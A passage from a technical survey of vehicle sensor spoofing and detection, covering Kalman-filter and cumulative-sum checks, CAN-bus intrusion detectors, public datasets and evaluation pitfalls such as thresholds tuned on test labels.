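Camera attacks often need no electronics either. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys them. In one experiment, sunlight reflected onto a 30 km/h sign made a classifier read it as 80 km/h. In another, marks that resembled dirt on the road led lane-keeping software to steer left. Attackers can also use electronic displays to show fake pedestrians or signs to a camera.

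Most of these experiments tested one sensor or one program, and a complete vehicle is harder to deceive. Zhang and colleagues examined 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, of which researchers had tested only four against fused sensors. A false object must also appear close to the car to make it brake hard, and spoofing one within 5 metres of a modern lidar remains difficult. Spoofing a moving object further away is more practical, because the car may predict that their paths will cross and brake.

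According to an earlier analysis cited by Nagata and colleagues, a position error as small as 0.29 metres on an ordinary road, or 0.74 metres on a highway, could be enough for a vehicle to leave its lane.

### Range and rate limits

The check that needs the least computation compares a reading with fixed limits. A car's wheel speed should lie between 0 and perhaps 250 km/h. A rate limit caps the change between successive readings. Hard braking slows a car by about 10 metres per second every second, or 0.36 km/h between frames 0.01 seconds apart. A limit of 1 km/h per frame leaves a margin above that, and a jump from 50 to 80 km/h is thirty times the limit. An ECU can check the rate with one subtraction and one comparison per frame.

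The limit has to allow for wheels locking, since a locking wheel loses speed much faster than the vehicle does. Developers can set the limit from recordings of emergency braking. They could instead suspend the check whenever the anti-lock system reports that it is active, but an attacker who can forge that report could switch the check off.

The slow attack described earlier, which adds 0.02 km/h per frame, uses only 2% of this limit and passes.

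### Agreement between sensors

Two sensors that measure the same quantity should agree to within their errors. Suppose the wheel speed has an error variance (the average squared error) of 0.20 metres squared per second squared, and a speed from other sensors has an error variance of 0.05 in the same units. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two speeds has a variance of 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 and a standard deviation of √0.25 = 0.5 metres per second (m/s).

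A disagreement between two sensors does not show which one is wrong, but with three sensors the software can use the median. If the sensors give 20.0, 20.3 and 25.0 m/s, the median is 20.3 m/s. An attacker who controls only one sensor cannot push the median outside the range of the other two readings.

The inertial unit is often the most useful sensor for checking position, because radio signals and laser light do not affect it. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) describes the same approach for phones, which also contain inertial sensors. Nagata and colleagues used this approach to detect their own lidar attack. Their defence compares the direction and speed of travel from lidar with those from dead reckoning, which calculates position by adding measured motion to a known starting point. It raises an alarm when a weighted sum of the two differences exceeds a threshold. In simulation,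 the defence had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.97 on routes that were not used to tune it. The researchers acknowledge that choosing the weights is still difficult when the route is not known in advance.

Redundancy fails when one cause can falsify all the readings that the software compares. If an attacker controls the ECU that processes all four wheel sensors, the four sensors give no more protection than one. Two inertial units of the same model may respond to the same sound, and Zhang and colleagues report that some drone controllers combine units with different resonances for this reason. A fused position that includes the satellite reading is not an independent check on that reading.

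Sensors of different kinds can also share a weakness. Gupta and Passerone describe patches that hid pedestrians from both visible-light and infrared detectors, and a lidar attack that placed false points where they agreed with the camera image. If two sensors are each wrong 1% of the time through independent faults, both are wrong at the same time only 0.01% of the time, but that figure does not apply when an attacker can deceive both with one object. A designer can look for such cases by listing any physical principle, ECU, bus or gateway that each pair of sensors shares.

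### Predicting a reading

A physical model gives the software another value to compare with a sensor's reading, calculated from how the vehicle was moving a moment earlier. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It keeps an estimate and a variance that measures the estimate's uncertainty. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu, 2026) gives a simple version for a car's speed, which assumes that the speed stays constant between readings.

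**Predict:**

predicted speed = last estimate

predicted variance = last variance + Q

**Correct:**

residual = reading − predicted speed

gain = predicted variance / (predicted variance + R)

new estimate = predicted speed + gain × residual

new variance = (1 − gain) × predicted variance

Q is the variance of the speed changes that the model leaves out, and R is the variance of the sensor's error. Suppose the last estimate is 20 m/s with a variance of 0.04, Q is 0.01 and R is 0.20. The prediction is 20 m/s with a variance of 0.05. If the next reading is 20.5 m/s, the residual is 0.5 and the gain is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2, so the estimate moves a fifth of the way towards the reading, to 20.1 m/s. Its variance returns to 0.04.

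Real filters track position, speed and direction together, using matrices instead of single numbers. An extended Kalman filter handles curved or other non-linear motion by approximating it with a straight line at each step.

The chi-squared test uses the residual to decide whether a reading is plausible:

statistic = residual² / variance of the residual

If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero, this statistic exceeds 6.63 for only 1% of genuine readings. When the test covers two quantities at once, the 1% limit is 9.21.

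The test is most useful when the prediction does not depend on the sensor under test. Suppose a car predicts its speed from the satellite receiver and inertial unit alone to test the wheel speed. The predicted speed is 20 m/s and, with the variances given above, the standard deviation of the residual is 0.5 m/s. A wheel reading of 22 m/s gives a statistic of (2 / 0.5)² = 16, which is above the threshold of 6.63 and raises an alarm. A reading of 21 m/s gives (1 / 0.5)² = 4 and passes. If navigation software then calculates position from the wheel speed, a steady error of 1 m/s shifts the estimated position by 60 metres in a minute.

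The test accepts any single error up to 1.29 m/s. Random noise pushes 1% of genuine readings over this limit. It would push about 28% of false readings over it if the attack added a steady error of 1 m/s, and about 6% if the error were 0.5 m/s. The attack therefore makes alarms more frequent, but software that judges each reading separately cannot detect this change.

### Adding up small errors

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the residuals:

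new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + residual / standard deviation − allowance)

The allowance stops ordinary noise from building up, and the test raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit. With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 8, a steady error of 1 m/s adds 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 at each reading:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared statistic (limit 6.63) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
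| Cumulative sum (limit 8) | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 9.0 |

At one reading per second, the sixth reading triggers an alarm when the estimated position is 6 metres wrong instead of 60. A second sum, with the sign of the residual reversed, detects speeds that are too low.

If residuals from untampered sensors are independent and normally distributed, this test gives a false alarm about once in 19,000 readings, compared with once in 100 for the chi-squared test at its 1% limit. But it is sensitive to harmless steady errors. A worn tyre that makes the measured wheel speed 2% too high causes an error of 0.4 m/s at 20 m/s, which raises an alarm after about 27 readings. The test is useful only if the software corrects for tyre size.

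Very small errors still take a long time to detect. An error of 0.2 m/s is below the allowance, so only noise can carry the sum over the limit. This takes roughly 170 readings on average, and by then the position is 34 metres wrong.

Sabir's team tested whether accumulating differences between sensors over time improves detection, using recordings from a real vehicle under slow satellite spoofing. The detector in their *Modeling* study compares the distance the car has moved according to successive satellite positions with the distance according to its onboard motion sensors. It scales the difference by its expected uncertainty, squares it, subtracts the normal level and adds the result to a running total that slowly fades. A neural network combines this total with other measures, such as how fast the difference is changing. On test data from the first of three sets of recordings, the full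 detector had a recall of 0.85 and raised its first alarm after 3.5 seconds. When the researchers removed the running total, recall fell to 0.12, the delay rose to 166 seconds and half of the attacks triggered no confirmed alarm.

This result supports accumulating evidence over time more than it supports using a neural network. On the third set, a single sequence with two attacks, a detector built on an ordinary extended Kalman filter took 25.5 seconds on average to detect an attack and gave no false alarms, while the new detector took 35 seconds and gave two. *Encoding*, the team's study of a different network, reports an F1 score of 0.98 on that set and alarms within four readings of the start of each attack. Both of the team's designs assume that the attacker cannot alter the onboard motion sensors.

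### When the filter follows the attacker

The cumulative sum worked in the example because the prediction stayed at 20 m/s. If the filter's only input is the wheel speed it is supposed to test, each correction moves the estimate towards the false value. With the earlier gain of 0.2, a steady error of 1 m/s gives residuals of 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on. The cumulative sum peaks at 4.4 on the seventh reading, well short of 8, and then falls. After ten readings the filter's estimate is 20.9 m/s, so the false speed looks almost normal.

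An attacker who knows the filter can keep every reading 0.2 m/s above the current prediction. The chi-squared statistic then stays at 0.16 and the cumulative sum stays at zero, while the speed estimate rises by 0.04 m/s per reading. At ten readings a second, the estimate goes from 20 to 30 m/s in 25 seconds. Random noise does not expose this attack, because the attacker controls every reading the filter uses to compute its residuals, so only a comparison with an independent source can reveal it.

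Ben Othmane and colleagues calculated how much false data a filter tolerates in adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The controller computes a safe gap from the car's estimated speed. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking of 3.4 m/s², the safe gap at 22 m/s is 104 metres, so at a true gap of 104 metres any estimate above 22 m/s violates the rule. A single false reading pushes the estimate over this threshold only if

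false reading > (threshold − (1 − gain) × prediction) / gain

If the filter predicts 20 m/s and has a gain of 0.2, a single reading must exceed (22 − 0.8 × 20) / 0.2 = 30 m/s to push the estimate past 22 m/s. A single reading of 29 m/s is therefore too low, but five successive readings of 23 m/s are enough.

In the researchers' simulation, a sustained offset in the reported speed ended in a collision. This shows that smoothing is no defence, but it is weaker evidence of how likely a crash would be in a real car. An overstated speed increases the required gap, which should make the car slow down, and the gap did grow at first. The later collision may therefore depend on details of the simulated controller.

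### The car ahead as a witness

A following car's motion depends on the car in front, which gives the filter information from outside the vehicle. Wang, Masoud and Khojandi (2020), in *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors*, used this idea in work that first appeared in 2019. They adopted five types of sensor anomaly from earlier research, a list that is still useful for planning tests:

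| Type | What happens to the readings | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Short | One abrupt jump | Rate limit or chi-squared test |
| Noise | Greater scatter over several readings | Variance over a short window |
| Bias | A constant offset for some time | Independent source with a cumulative sum |
| Gradual drift | An offset that grows | Independent source with a cumulative sum |
| Miss | No readings | Timer |

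The study tested the first four. Its filter predicted the car's motion with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that calculates a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference between the two cars' speeds. Information about the car ahead arrives with a delay, which gives the residuals a constant offset. The chi-squared test assumes that residuals average zero, so the offset makes it unreliable. The researchers therefore replaced it with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal residuals.

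The performance measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous reading scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the smallest anomalies, with no delay, the chi-squared test scored 0.73 without the car-following model and 0.92 with it. The learned boundary raised the score only slightly, to 0.94, so most of the improvement came from the information about the vehicle ahead.

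The same researchers' follow-up, *Anomaly Detection in Connected and Automated Vehicles using an Augmented State Formulation* (2020), returned to the chi-squared test and made the filter estimate the offset as an additional quantity. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, this augmented filter raised the AUC for the study's smallest anomalies from 0.58 to 0.73. Without a delay, there was no offset to correct, and the augmented filter scored slightly lower than the ordinary one (0.867 against 0.871).

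Both studies probably overstate how well the method works. Only the leader's speed came from a real drive. The researchers generated the follower's motion with the same driver model that the detector used for its predictions, and a human driver would fit that model less well.

Both studies also assume that the leader's data are true. Connected vehicles can broadcast their position, speed and braking to others within about 400 metres, and an attacker with a transmitter can broadcast false values. Wang and colleagues write that this could, for example, cause unnecessary braking. They also concede that the detector will miss an attack that falsifies both the leader's data and the car's own readings so that they agree under the driver model.

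The car's own sensors can test some of these messages. If a message reports a stationary car 30 metres ahead and the radar shows an empty lane for 100 metres, the message is probably false. A warning about a car around the next bend is useful because the sensors cannot detect that car, but this also makes the warning harder to test. Several vehicles can confirm each other's reports, but one transmitter may pose as several vehicles, and Zhang and colleagues note that such schemes depend on reliable communication and on whom the vehicles trust. Ben Othmane and colleagues describe a simulation of vehicles merging on a highway in which corrupting even a limited fraction of the messages led to some collisions. One compromise is for the car to increase its following distance after an unconfirmed warning but brake hard only when its own sensors confirm it.

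### Learned models

Learned models need the most data and computation of the four kinds of check, but they can use relations between signals that nobody has written as a formula. In *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) built one for braking-related data in a Kia Soul. One engine-torque signal in their recordings was closely correlated with five others, including throttle position, so changing it alone would disrupt those correlations.

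The researchers decoded 20 signals from about 32 minutes of normal traffic and divided the recording into 1,894 overlapping ten-second windows. In half of the windows, they chose one second at random and replaced values in 11 signals with random values from each signal's normal range. An LSTM, the type of network with memory described earlier, then classified each window as normal or attacked. It classified 188 of the 189 test windows correctly, an accuracy of 99.47%. Sending a message, testing it and diverting it if necessary took 7.76 milliseconds on average, less than the 10 milliseconds between frames.

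These attacks were easy to detect because random values jump from one reading to the next. A rate limit might have caught many of them with almost no computation, although a range limit would have missed them all because every false value was in the normal range. Neighbouring windows also share nine of their ten seconds, so test windows may closely resemble ones used in training. The study shows that a learned model can run fast enough, but not how it would handle a slow drift that keeps all the correlated signals consistent.

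### Replacing a suspect reading

After an alarm, the vehicle still needs a speed and a position. Wang and colleagues' filters discard the suspect reading and use the prediction instead. This works well for a single faulty value because the next good reading corrects any small error.

Rejecting a suspect reading can cause a large error if the reading is true. Suppose the simple speed filter receives ten readings a second, and a driver travelling at 20 m/s suddenly brakes at 8 m/s². The first reading, 19.2, gives a statistic of 2.56 and passes, and the estimate falls to 19.84. The second, 18.4, gives 8.3, so the filter rejects it and keeps 19.84. Every later reading is further from the prediction, so the filter rejects them all. One second after braking began, the car is travelling at 12 m/s, but the filter's estimate is still 19.84. Adding measured acceleration to the prediction prevents this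 failure. A limit on consecutive rejections is a useful second safeguard, though an attacker can keep sending false readings until the limit is reached.

A substitute also becomes less accurate over time. If the inertial unit's 0.05 m/s² error from the earlier example were sideways, the car could leave its lane after 3.4 seconds on an ordinary road or 5.4 seconds on a highway. Dead reckoning can therefore cover a short interruption or a controlled stop, but not an attack that lasts several minutes. Nagata and colleagues' lidar defence switches to dead reckoning during an attack. When the attack ends, it restarts the localisation software and joins the new track to the old one. In simulation, this prevented the sharp growth in position error that occurred without the defence.

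Ben Othmane and colleagues consider substitution too fragile against an attacker who may inject false readings faster than genuine ones arrive. In their design, an alert from the intrusion detector overrides the cruise control and brakes the car. They prove that this avoids a collision with the car ahead if the detector is perfectly accurate and responds within the reaction time built into the safe gap. They acknowledge that perfect accuracy is unrealistic. In simulations with imperfect detectors, the time before a crash rose markedly once accuracy exceeded about 0.95.

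The proof does not cover the car behind. The design also keeps the brakes on after the first alert, so a single false alarm brings the car to a stop, possibly in fast traffic. At ten readings a second, the chi-squared test at its 1% limit would give a false alarm every ten seconds on average, and even the cumulative-sum test would give one about every half hour. These rates may be far too high for a check that controls the brakes, even if they are acceptable for one that only discards single readings.

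## Choosing, training and testing a detector

A machine-learning detector learns normal traffic patterns from recordings, so the developer has to choose the detector's inputs, the recordings and the test. The threat model guides the choice of inputs. In *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025) examined 53 vehicle intrusion detectors and found that most focus on particular kinds of attack and neglect the rest.

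Masquerade attacks show the differences between detector designs most clearly, and they are also realistic. Verma, Iannacone and colleagues (2020) explain in *Addressing the Lack of Comparability & Testing in CAN Intrusion Detection Research* that Miller and Valasek needed one for their 2015 attack on the Jeep. The car turned off its collision prevention system when it received conflicting messages, so Miller and Valasek had to silence the genuine messages first.

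### What each family can detect

A message-sequence model stores the orders in which identifiers appear. Suppose that in attack-free recordings the identifier after 0B0 is always 2C4 or 3A1. If an attacker adds a false 0B0 frame straight after the genuine one, the model raises an alert because the pair 0B0, 0B0 never appeared in those recordings. A masquerade attack leaves the order unchanged, so this kind of model cannot detect it.

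Besides the one-class support vector machine described earlier, a common one-class classifier is Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random again and again. Unusual points end up alone after fewer splits, and the score reflects this:

score = 2^(−h / c)

Here h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the point, and c is the average expected for a dataset of the same size. A typical point has h = c and scores 0.5, while a point that needs half as many splits scores 0.71. The classifier can detect a masquerade attack only if its inputs include payload statistics.

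A tree ensemble combines many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs. It is usually trained on labelled examples of attacks. Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, gave such models the eight payload bytes of one frame at a time, without the identifier or any earlier frame. A model trained this way can learn that a certain byte equals 255 only during attacks, but it cannot detect that the speed jumped from 50 to 80 km/h in a hundredth of a second, because both values are ordinary on their own. Labelled examples can also be scarce. For one of the six attack types in their data, only 88 of 58,020 frames were malicious.

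Autoencoders and recurrent predictors are better suited to detecting masquerade attacks because they can flag a value that conflicts with other signals or with the same signal's recent values. But they need more computation, and most designs also need decoded signals.

| Family | Usual input | Can it detect a masquerade attack? | Computing on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message-sequence model | Order of identifiers | No | Very low |
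| One-class classifier | Statistics for each identifier | Only with payload statistics | Low |
| Tree ensemble | Payload bytes or statistics | Only if the values resemble labelled attacks | Low |
| Autoencoder | Many signals over a short period | Yes, if the false value breaks a relation between signals | High |
| Recurrent predictor | History of each signal | Yes, if the false value breaks with that history | High |

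"Yes" in the table means "in principle". Ameen, Moriano and Ahmed (2026), in *Phantom of the Masquerade*, show how much a detector's performance depends on the attack. Their detector divides traffic into windows of 50 to 400 frames and turns each window into a graph. Each identifier is a node that carries the mean and standard deviation of its signals, and arrows connect identifiers that follow one another. A small neural network, trained on labelled windows, then classifies the graph as normal or attacked.

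The researchers tested it on five simulated masquerade attacks from ROAD, a public dataset. Its average AUC was 0.999 when the attacker sent four contradictory wheel speeds, 0.89 to 0.91 when a single bit for the reversing lights was false, and 0.831 when the engine coolant temperature was stuck at its maximum. The coolant value is extreme, but its frame appears only ten times a second. Of the shortest windows, which last about 0.02 seconds, 78% contained no coolant frame and therefore no trace of the attack.

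Even 0.831 overstates how well the detector works. Only 5.4% of the windows in that test contained the attack, so random guessing would give an average precision of 0.054. The detector's average precision was 0.218, so most of its alerts would be false at many threshold settings.

In *Benchmarking Unsupervised Online IDS for Masquerade Attacks in CAN*, Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues (2024) tested four simpler detectors that look for changes in the relations between signals and need no labelled attacks. None of them detected every type of attack in ROAD. The best one groups signals into a hierarchy of clusters and checks whether the hierarchy changes, but it needed more computation than the others. The coolant attack was among the easiest to detect in this study but the hardest for Ameen and colleagues' detector. Different inputs and window lengths may explain this, so a developer cannot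 assume that an attack that is easy to detect with one design will be easy with another.

### What fits on board

A detector that judges every frame has an average of 500 microseconds per frame when 2,000 frames arrive each second. *SecCAN* (2025) describes a small neural network that uses 4-bit numbers and is built into the CAN controller. It takes 36.5 microseconds, so it can label a frame as normal or malicious before the frame has fully arrived.

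Ameen and colleagues measured a processing time of 2.3 to 5.9 milliseconds per window on a laptop processor. The neural network took less than 0.4 milliseconds, and building the graph took most of the rest. With a new window every 50 frames, ROAD's traffic of about 2,240 frames a second produces 45 windows a second. The detector could process 168 a second at its slowest setting, or 3.7 times as many. That margin could disappear on an automotive processor, which is slower than a laptop's. The measurement also excludes the time needed to decode the signals.

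Compression can reduce the memory and computing time that a larger model needs. In *FAST-IDS*, Devika, Hari and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage detector. The first stage reconstructs a vehicle's position, speed, acceleration and heading, and flags data that it reconstructs badly. The second sorts the flagged data into 19 types of attack. To shrink the networks, the researchers removed the 40% of filters with the smallest weights, retrained the rest, and stored the numbers as low-precision integers. This made the model 77.2% smaller and cut its running time by about half, but its performance fell by about 5%.

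On a Jetson Nano, a small computer for embedded AI, the compressed detector took 102.62 seconds to process 10,000 sequences from 526 vehicles. This is 195 milliseconds per vehicle, although the paper's conclusion misprints it as 0.195 milliseconds. The program used about 3.3 gigabytes of memory, far more than a typical ECU has. The test used simulated messages between vehicles, so it does not show how well the design would work on CAN traffic.

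The results also show that accuracy can mislead when there are many classes. The second stage had an accuracy of 97.9% but a recall of only 78.8%, probably because the researchers computed accuracy for each attack type separately and averaged the results. A misclassified sequence would then count as an error for its true type and the predicted type, but as a correct answer for the other 17. If the types are equally common, a recall of 78.8% gives an accuracy of 1 − 2 × 0.212 / 19, or 97.8%.

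### The public recordings

Most researchers cannot safely attack a moving car, so they test detectors on a few public datasets. In the table, flooding means sending frames at a very high rate, fuzzing means sending random frames, and replay means resending recorded ones. The flaws listed were reported mainly in reviews by Verma and colleagues, who also created ROAD, and by Koltai and colleagues, from the laboratory that created CrySyS.

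| Dataset | Source of the traffic | Attacks | Main flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIDS (2017) | Kia Soul, about 1 hour | Flooding, fuzzing, "impersonation" | No labels on false frames; genuine ECU still transmits during the "impersonation" |
| Survival (2018) | Three cars, 12 minutes in total | Flooding, fuzzing, false frames for one identifier | Only 60 to 90 seconds of attack-free traffic per car |
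| Car-Hacking (2018) | Hyundai Sonata, 7.6 hours | Flooding, fuzzing, false gear and engine speed | Car stationary during attacks but moving in the normal data |
| SynCAN (2019) | Software at Bosch, 24.8 hours | Simulated, including slow drifts | No real car, no raw frames, no separate attack-free test data |
| CIDv2 (2019) | Opel Astra, Renault Clio and a test bench, 1.7 hours | Nearly all made by editing logs | Edited timestamps ignore how frames compete for the bus |
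| ROAD (2020) | One car, about 3.5 hours | Real false frames, simulated masquerade | One car; attacks recorded on rollers; mostly extreme values |
| DAGA (2022) | Volvo V40 | Replay, fuzzing, flooding | No masquerade attacks; few attack-free windows in the attack recordings |
| CrySyS (2020, extended 2023) | One car, over 2.5 hours of normal traffic | False speed and engine speed, including gradual changes | The editing tool cannot show how a real car would react |

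Car-Hacking seems to be the most widely used dataset, and its flaw is serious because a model trained on a moving car and tested on a stationary one may score well by recognising that the car has stopped. The attacks are also crude. In *Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks*, Hegde, Reddy and Sheelavant (2026) found that a trivial rule reached an F1 score above 0.99 on every attack in the dataset. The rule only checks for an unknown identifier, one identifier that dominates the traffic, or a byte that never changes. The same score from a neural network is therefore not evidence that the network is any better than this rule.

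Attacks made by editing a log have a different weakness. On a real bus, an added frame occupies the wires and delays the frames behind it. Someone who inserts a frame into a log has to make up these delays, and a detector may learn to recognise the made-up timing.

ROAD avoids much of this. The researchers placed a car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place, and drove it during the attacks. They sent one false frame immediately after each genuine one and watched the effect. In the wheel-speed attack, for instance, the accelerator stopped working. To simulate a masquerade attack, they later deleted the genuine frames from the recording. Every remaining frame had appeared on the bus, in the order recorded. *CANMentor* nevertheless had to leave out some of ROAD's attack recordings because it found no public labels for them.

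According to *AI-Driven Intrusion Detection Systems (IDS) on the ROAD Dataset* (2024), no public dataset contained a real masquerade attack at that time. Most of ROAD's simulated masquerade attacks force a signal to an extreme value, and Ameen and colleagues warn that tests on them may overstate a detector's performance against an attacker who chooses plausible values. SynCAN includes slow drifts, like the rise from 50 to 80 km/h described earlier, but its traffic is artificial. A developer can test that attack on real traffic by applying it to recordings with the CrySyS tool, provided they describe the attack as simulated when they report the test.

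### Five methods on seven datasets

A detector that performs well on one dataset may fail on another. Koltai and colleagues tested this in June 2026 by running five published methods on seven datasets under the same training rules. They trained every method only on attack-free traffic. They used default or published settings where they could and avoided extensive tuning, reasoning that a manufacturer could not retune a detector by hand for every car.

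FlowNGram is a message-sequence model. MBA-OCSVM is a one-class support vector machine that uses identifiers, frequencies and other statistics. AssocRules groups payload values into typical vehicle states and learns which states occur together. The researchers tested these three on attacks that add frames, remove frames or change their contents. They tested CANShield and CANet, the two signal-reconstructing designs described earlier, only on attacks that alter signal values. The table gives each method's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC).

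| Dataset | FlowNGram | MBA-OCSVM | AssocRules | CANShield | CANet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Hacking | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.98 | – | – |
| OTIDS | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.00 | – | – |
| DAGA | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.56 | – | – |
| CIDv2, Opel Astra | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.00 | – | – |
| CIDv2, Renault Clio | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.88 | – | – |
| CIDv2, test bench | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.45 | – | – |
| SynCAN | – | – | – | 0.84 | 0.86 |
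| CrySyS | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| ROAD | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

No method was best on every dataset, but each did well on the data from its original publication. FlowNGram was almost perfect on DAGA, which FlowNGram's inventors had recorded, but scored 0.12 on ROAD. CANet fell from 0.86 on SynCAN to 0.17 on ROAD. The researchers suspect that CANet is better suited to SynCAN's few, similar signals than to the many different ones in a real car.

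MBA-OCSVM's MCC dropped from 0.96 on Car-Hacking to 0.10 on DAGA, although its F1 score on DAGA was 97.8%. As described earlier, F1 can be misleadingly high when most of the data contains attacks, and few of the one-second DAGA windows were free of them. With so few normal windows, the MCC is also a rough estimate.

The CIDv2 rows best show the effect of changing cars, because the Opel and Renault data contain the same attacks. AssocRules scored 0.00 on one car and 0.88 on the other, probably because the cars' normal traffic differs.

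Results also differed widely between attacks, which the average does not show. MBA-OCSVM had an F1 score of 94.2% for flooding and 90.4% for false frames with one chosen identifier, but only 33.8% for manipulated signals and 2.7% for replay. For suspension attacks, none of the three methods with results by attack type exceeded 13.5%, though the timer described earlier would detect a silenced ECU with almost no computation. Koltai and colleagues therefore recommend combining several lightweight detectors that cover different attacks, and running computationally demanding ones only on the remaining traffic.

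### Thresholds chosen with the answers in hand

Even these scores are optimistic for the methods that produce an anomaly score, because Koltai and colleagues chose each threshold to maximize the F1 score on the test data. Choosing a threshold this way requires labels that show where the attacks are, and a manufacturer doesn't have those labels for the traffic its cars will meet in the future.

In an appendix to the study, the researchers instead set CANet's threshold at preset percentiles of the score, from the 95th to the 99.9th. Its F1 score on ROAD was then about 8%, compared with 15.6% at the best threshold. A threshold at the 99.9th percentile should flag about 0.1% of data that resemble those used to set it. It flagged about 22% of ROAD's normal test data, so the model must have scored that traffic quite differently from the data used to set the threshold.

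CANShield's results also depended on its settings. Its precision on ROAD was 99.6% with strict thresholds for the size and duration of the reconstruction error and 78.7% with looser ones, while recall stayed between 55% and 56%. But the best settings for ROAD were not the best for CrySyS, and a developer who chooses them separately for each test set is again using the test labels to tune the detector.

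Mistakes in arithmetic can be harder to notice. Koltai and colleagues had planned to include SAIDuCANT, a timing detector that Olufowobi and colleagues published in 2020. When they reimplemented it, they found that the published confusion matrix appeared to swap the true positives and true negatives, which made the results look much better. Olufowobi and colleagues confirmed the inconsistency. Other researchers had already cited the paper widely.

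For example, the invented detector from the first section found 10 of 100 attack frames and passed 9,810 of 9,900 normal ones. After the swap, the table contains 9,810 true positives, 10 true negatives and 90 errors of each kind. Recall and precision rise from 10% to 99.1%, but the MCC stays at 0.09 because its formula treats true positives and true negatives alike. A reader can also find the mistake by adding up the row for attack frames, which now totals 9,900 although the dataset has only 100.

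### Comparing each identifier with itself

The methods above often fail because "normal" varies so much between identifiers and between cars. Hegde and colleagues address the first problem. For each identifier they compute 14 statistics over a sliding window, such as the average interval between frames and the variety of byte values. They then express each statistic as a standardised residual:

residual = (value − mean for this identifier) / standard deviation for this identifier

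If the intervals between 0B0 frames average 10 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 0.5, a window with an average of 5 milliseconds has a residual of −10, which is extreme. Without this step, the detector would receive only the 5-millisecond average, which may be normal for another identifier on the same bus.

Replacing the raw statistics with residuals raised an Isolation Forest's F1 score from 0.000 to 0.992 on false engine-speed frames from Car-Hacking. Across six kinds of detector, residuals raised the average F1 score in 21 of 24 combinations of detector and attack on Car-Hacking, and in 30 of 36 on ROAD. The method took only about 0.2 seconds to score 20,000 windows, although the test program used 525 megabytes of memory, mostly to store the windows.

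On ROAD, the method found nearly all attacks on a single identifier but flagged 2% to 5% of normal windows. Its recall was 34% for fuzzing on ROAD and 1% for flooding on Car-Hacking, where the false frames use an identifier that has no history to compare with. The assumed attacker adds frames under genuine identifiers, so these results are weak evidence about masquerade attacks.

Even with residuals, the detector transferred poorly between cars. When the researchers moved a trained detector from one dataset to another without adjustment, it flagged every normal window. When they moved one from a Hyundai Sonata to a Kia Soul, which share 22 identifiers, recall stayed at or above 94%, but the detector flagged 25% to 47% of normal windows. After recalibration with data from the new source, F1 scores recovered to between 0.66 and 0.88, except for 0.15 on one dataset. A manufacturer should therefore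 expect to collect attack-free traffic from every model it sells, and to do so again when the traffic changes after deployment.

### From a false-positive rate to alarms per hour

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the single identifier in the earlier example produced 360 false alerts an hour. A busy CAN bus carries about 2,000 frames a second, or 7.2 million an hour, so a detector that judges every frame would raise 7,200 false alerts an hour at the same rate. At 2%, the lower end of Hegde and colleagues' range on ROAD, it would raise 144,000.

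Suppose the manufacturer can accept one false alarm per 1,000 driving hours. Even that means 100 a day in a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive for an hour. The required rate per frame is

1 / (7,200,000 × 1,000) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 1.4 in ten billion. No dataset in the table above is large enough to measure such a rate.

Grouping frames into events makes the target more realistic. If the detector makes one decision a second instead of 2,000, it makes 3.6 million decisions in 1,000 hours and needs a rate of about 2.8 in ten million. Another option is to keep the frame-by-frame detector but require several alerts close together. Suppose the software collects the frames of each identifier in blocks of ten and raises an alarm only if enough of them trigger an alert. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per frame and independent errors, the results are:

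| Alerts required in a block of ten | False alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 7,200 an hour |
| 2 | About 32 an hour |
| 3 | One in 12 hours |
| 4 | One in 6,600 hours |

The rule somewhat reduces detection speed and recall. A block of ten frames takes a tenth of a second to fill for wheel speed, but a full second for coolant, whose frames appear only ten times a second. If the detector recognises only 30% of false frames, a block reaches four alerts 35% of the time, but at least one of the ten wheel-speed blocks in a second does so 98.7% of the time.

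The last row of the table is too optimistic, because false alerts are rarely independent. Emergency braking or a worn sensor can produce dozens of odd readings in a row, and these meet the four-alert rule as easily as an attack does. The developer therefore has to count false alarms on real drives. If a detector raises none in a given number of hours, the true hourly rate is below 3 divided by that number, with 95% confidence. ROAD's three hours of attack-free traffic can show only that the rate is below one an hour. To support a claim of less than one per 1,000 hours, the manufacturer needs 3,000 hours without a false alarm. A hundred test cars, each driven for an hour a day, can collect these hours in a month, with the detector recording its alarms but not acting on them.

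### A test procedure

The failures above suggest a procedure that a developer can follow and a reviewer can check.

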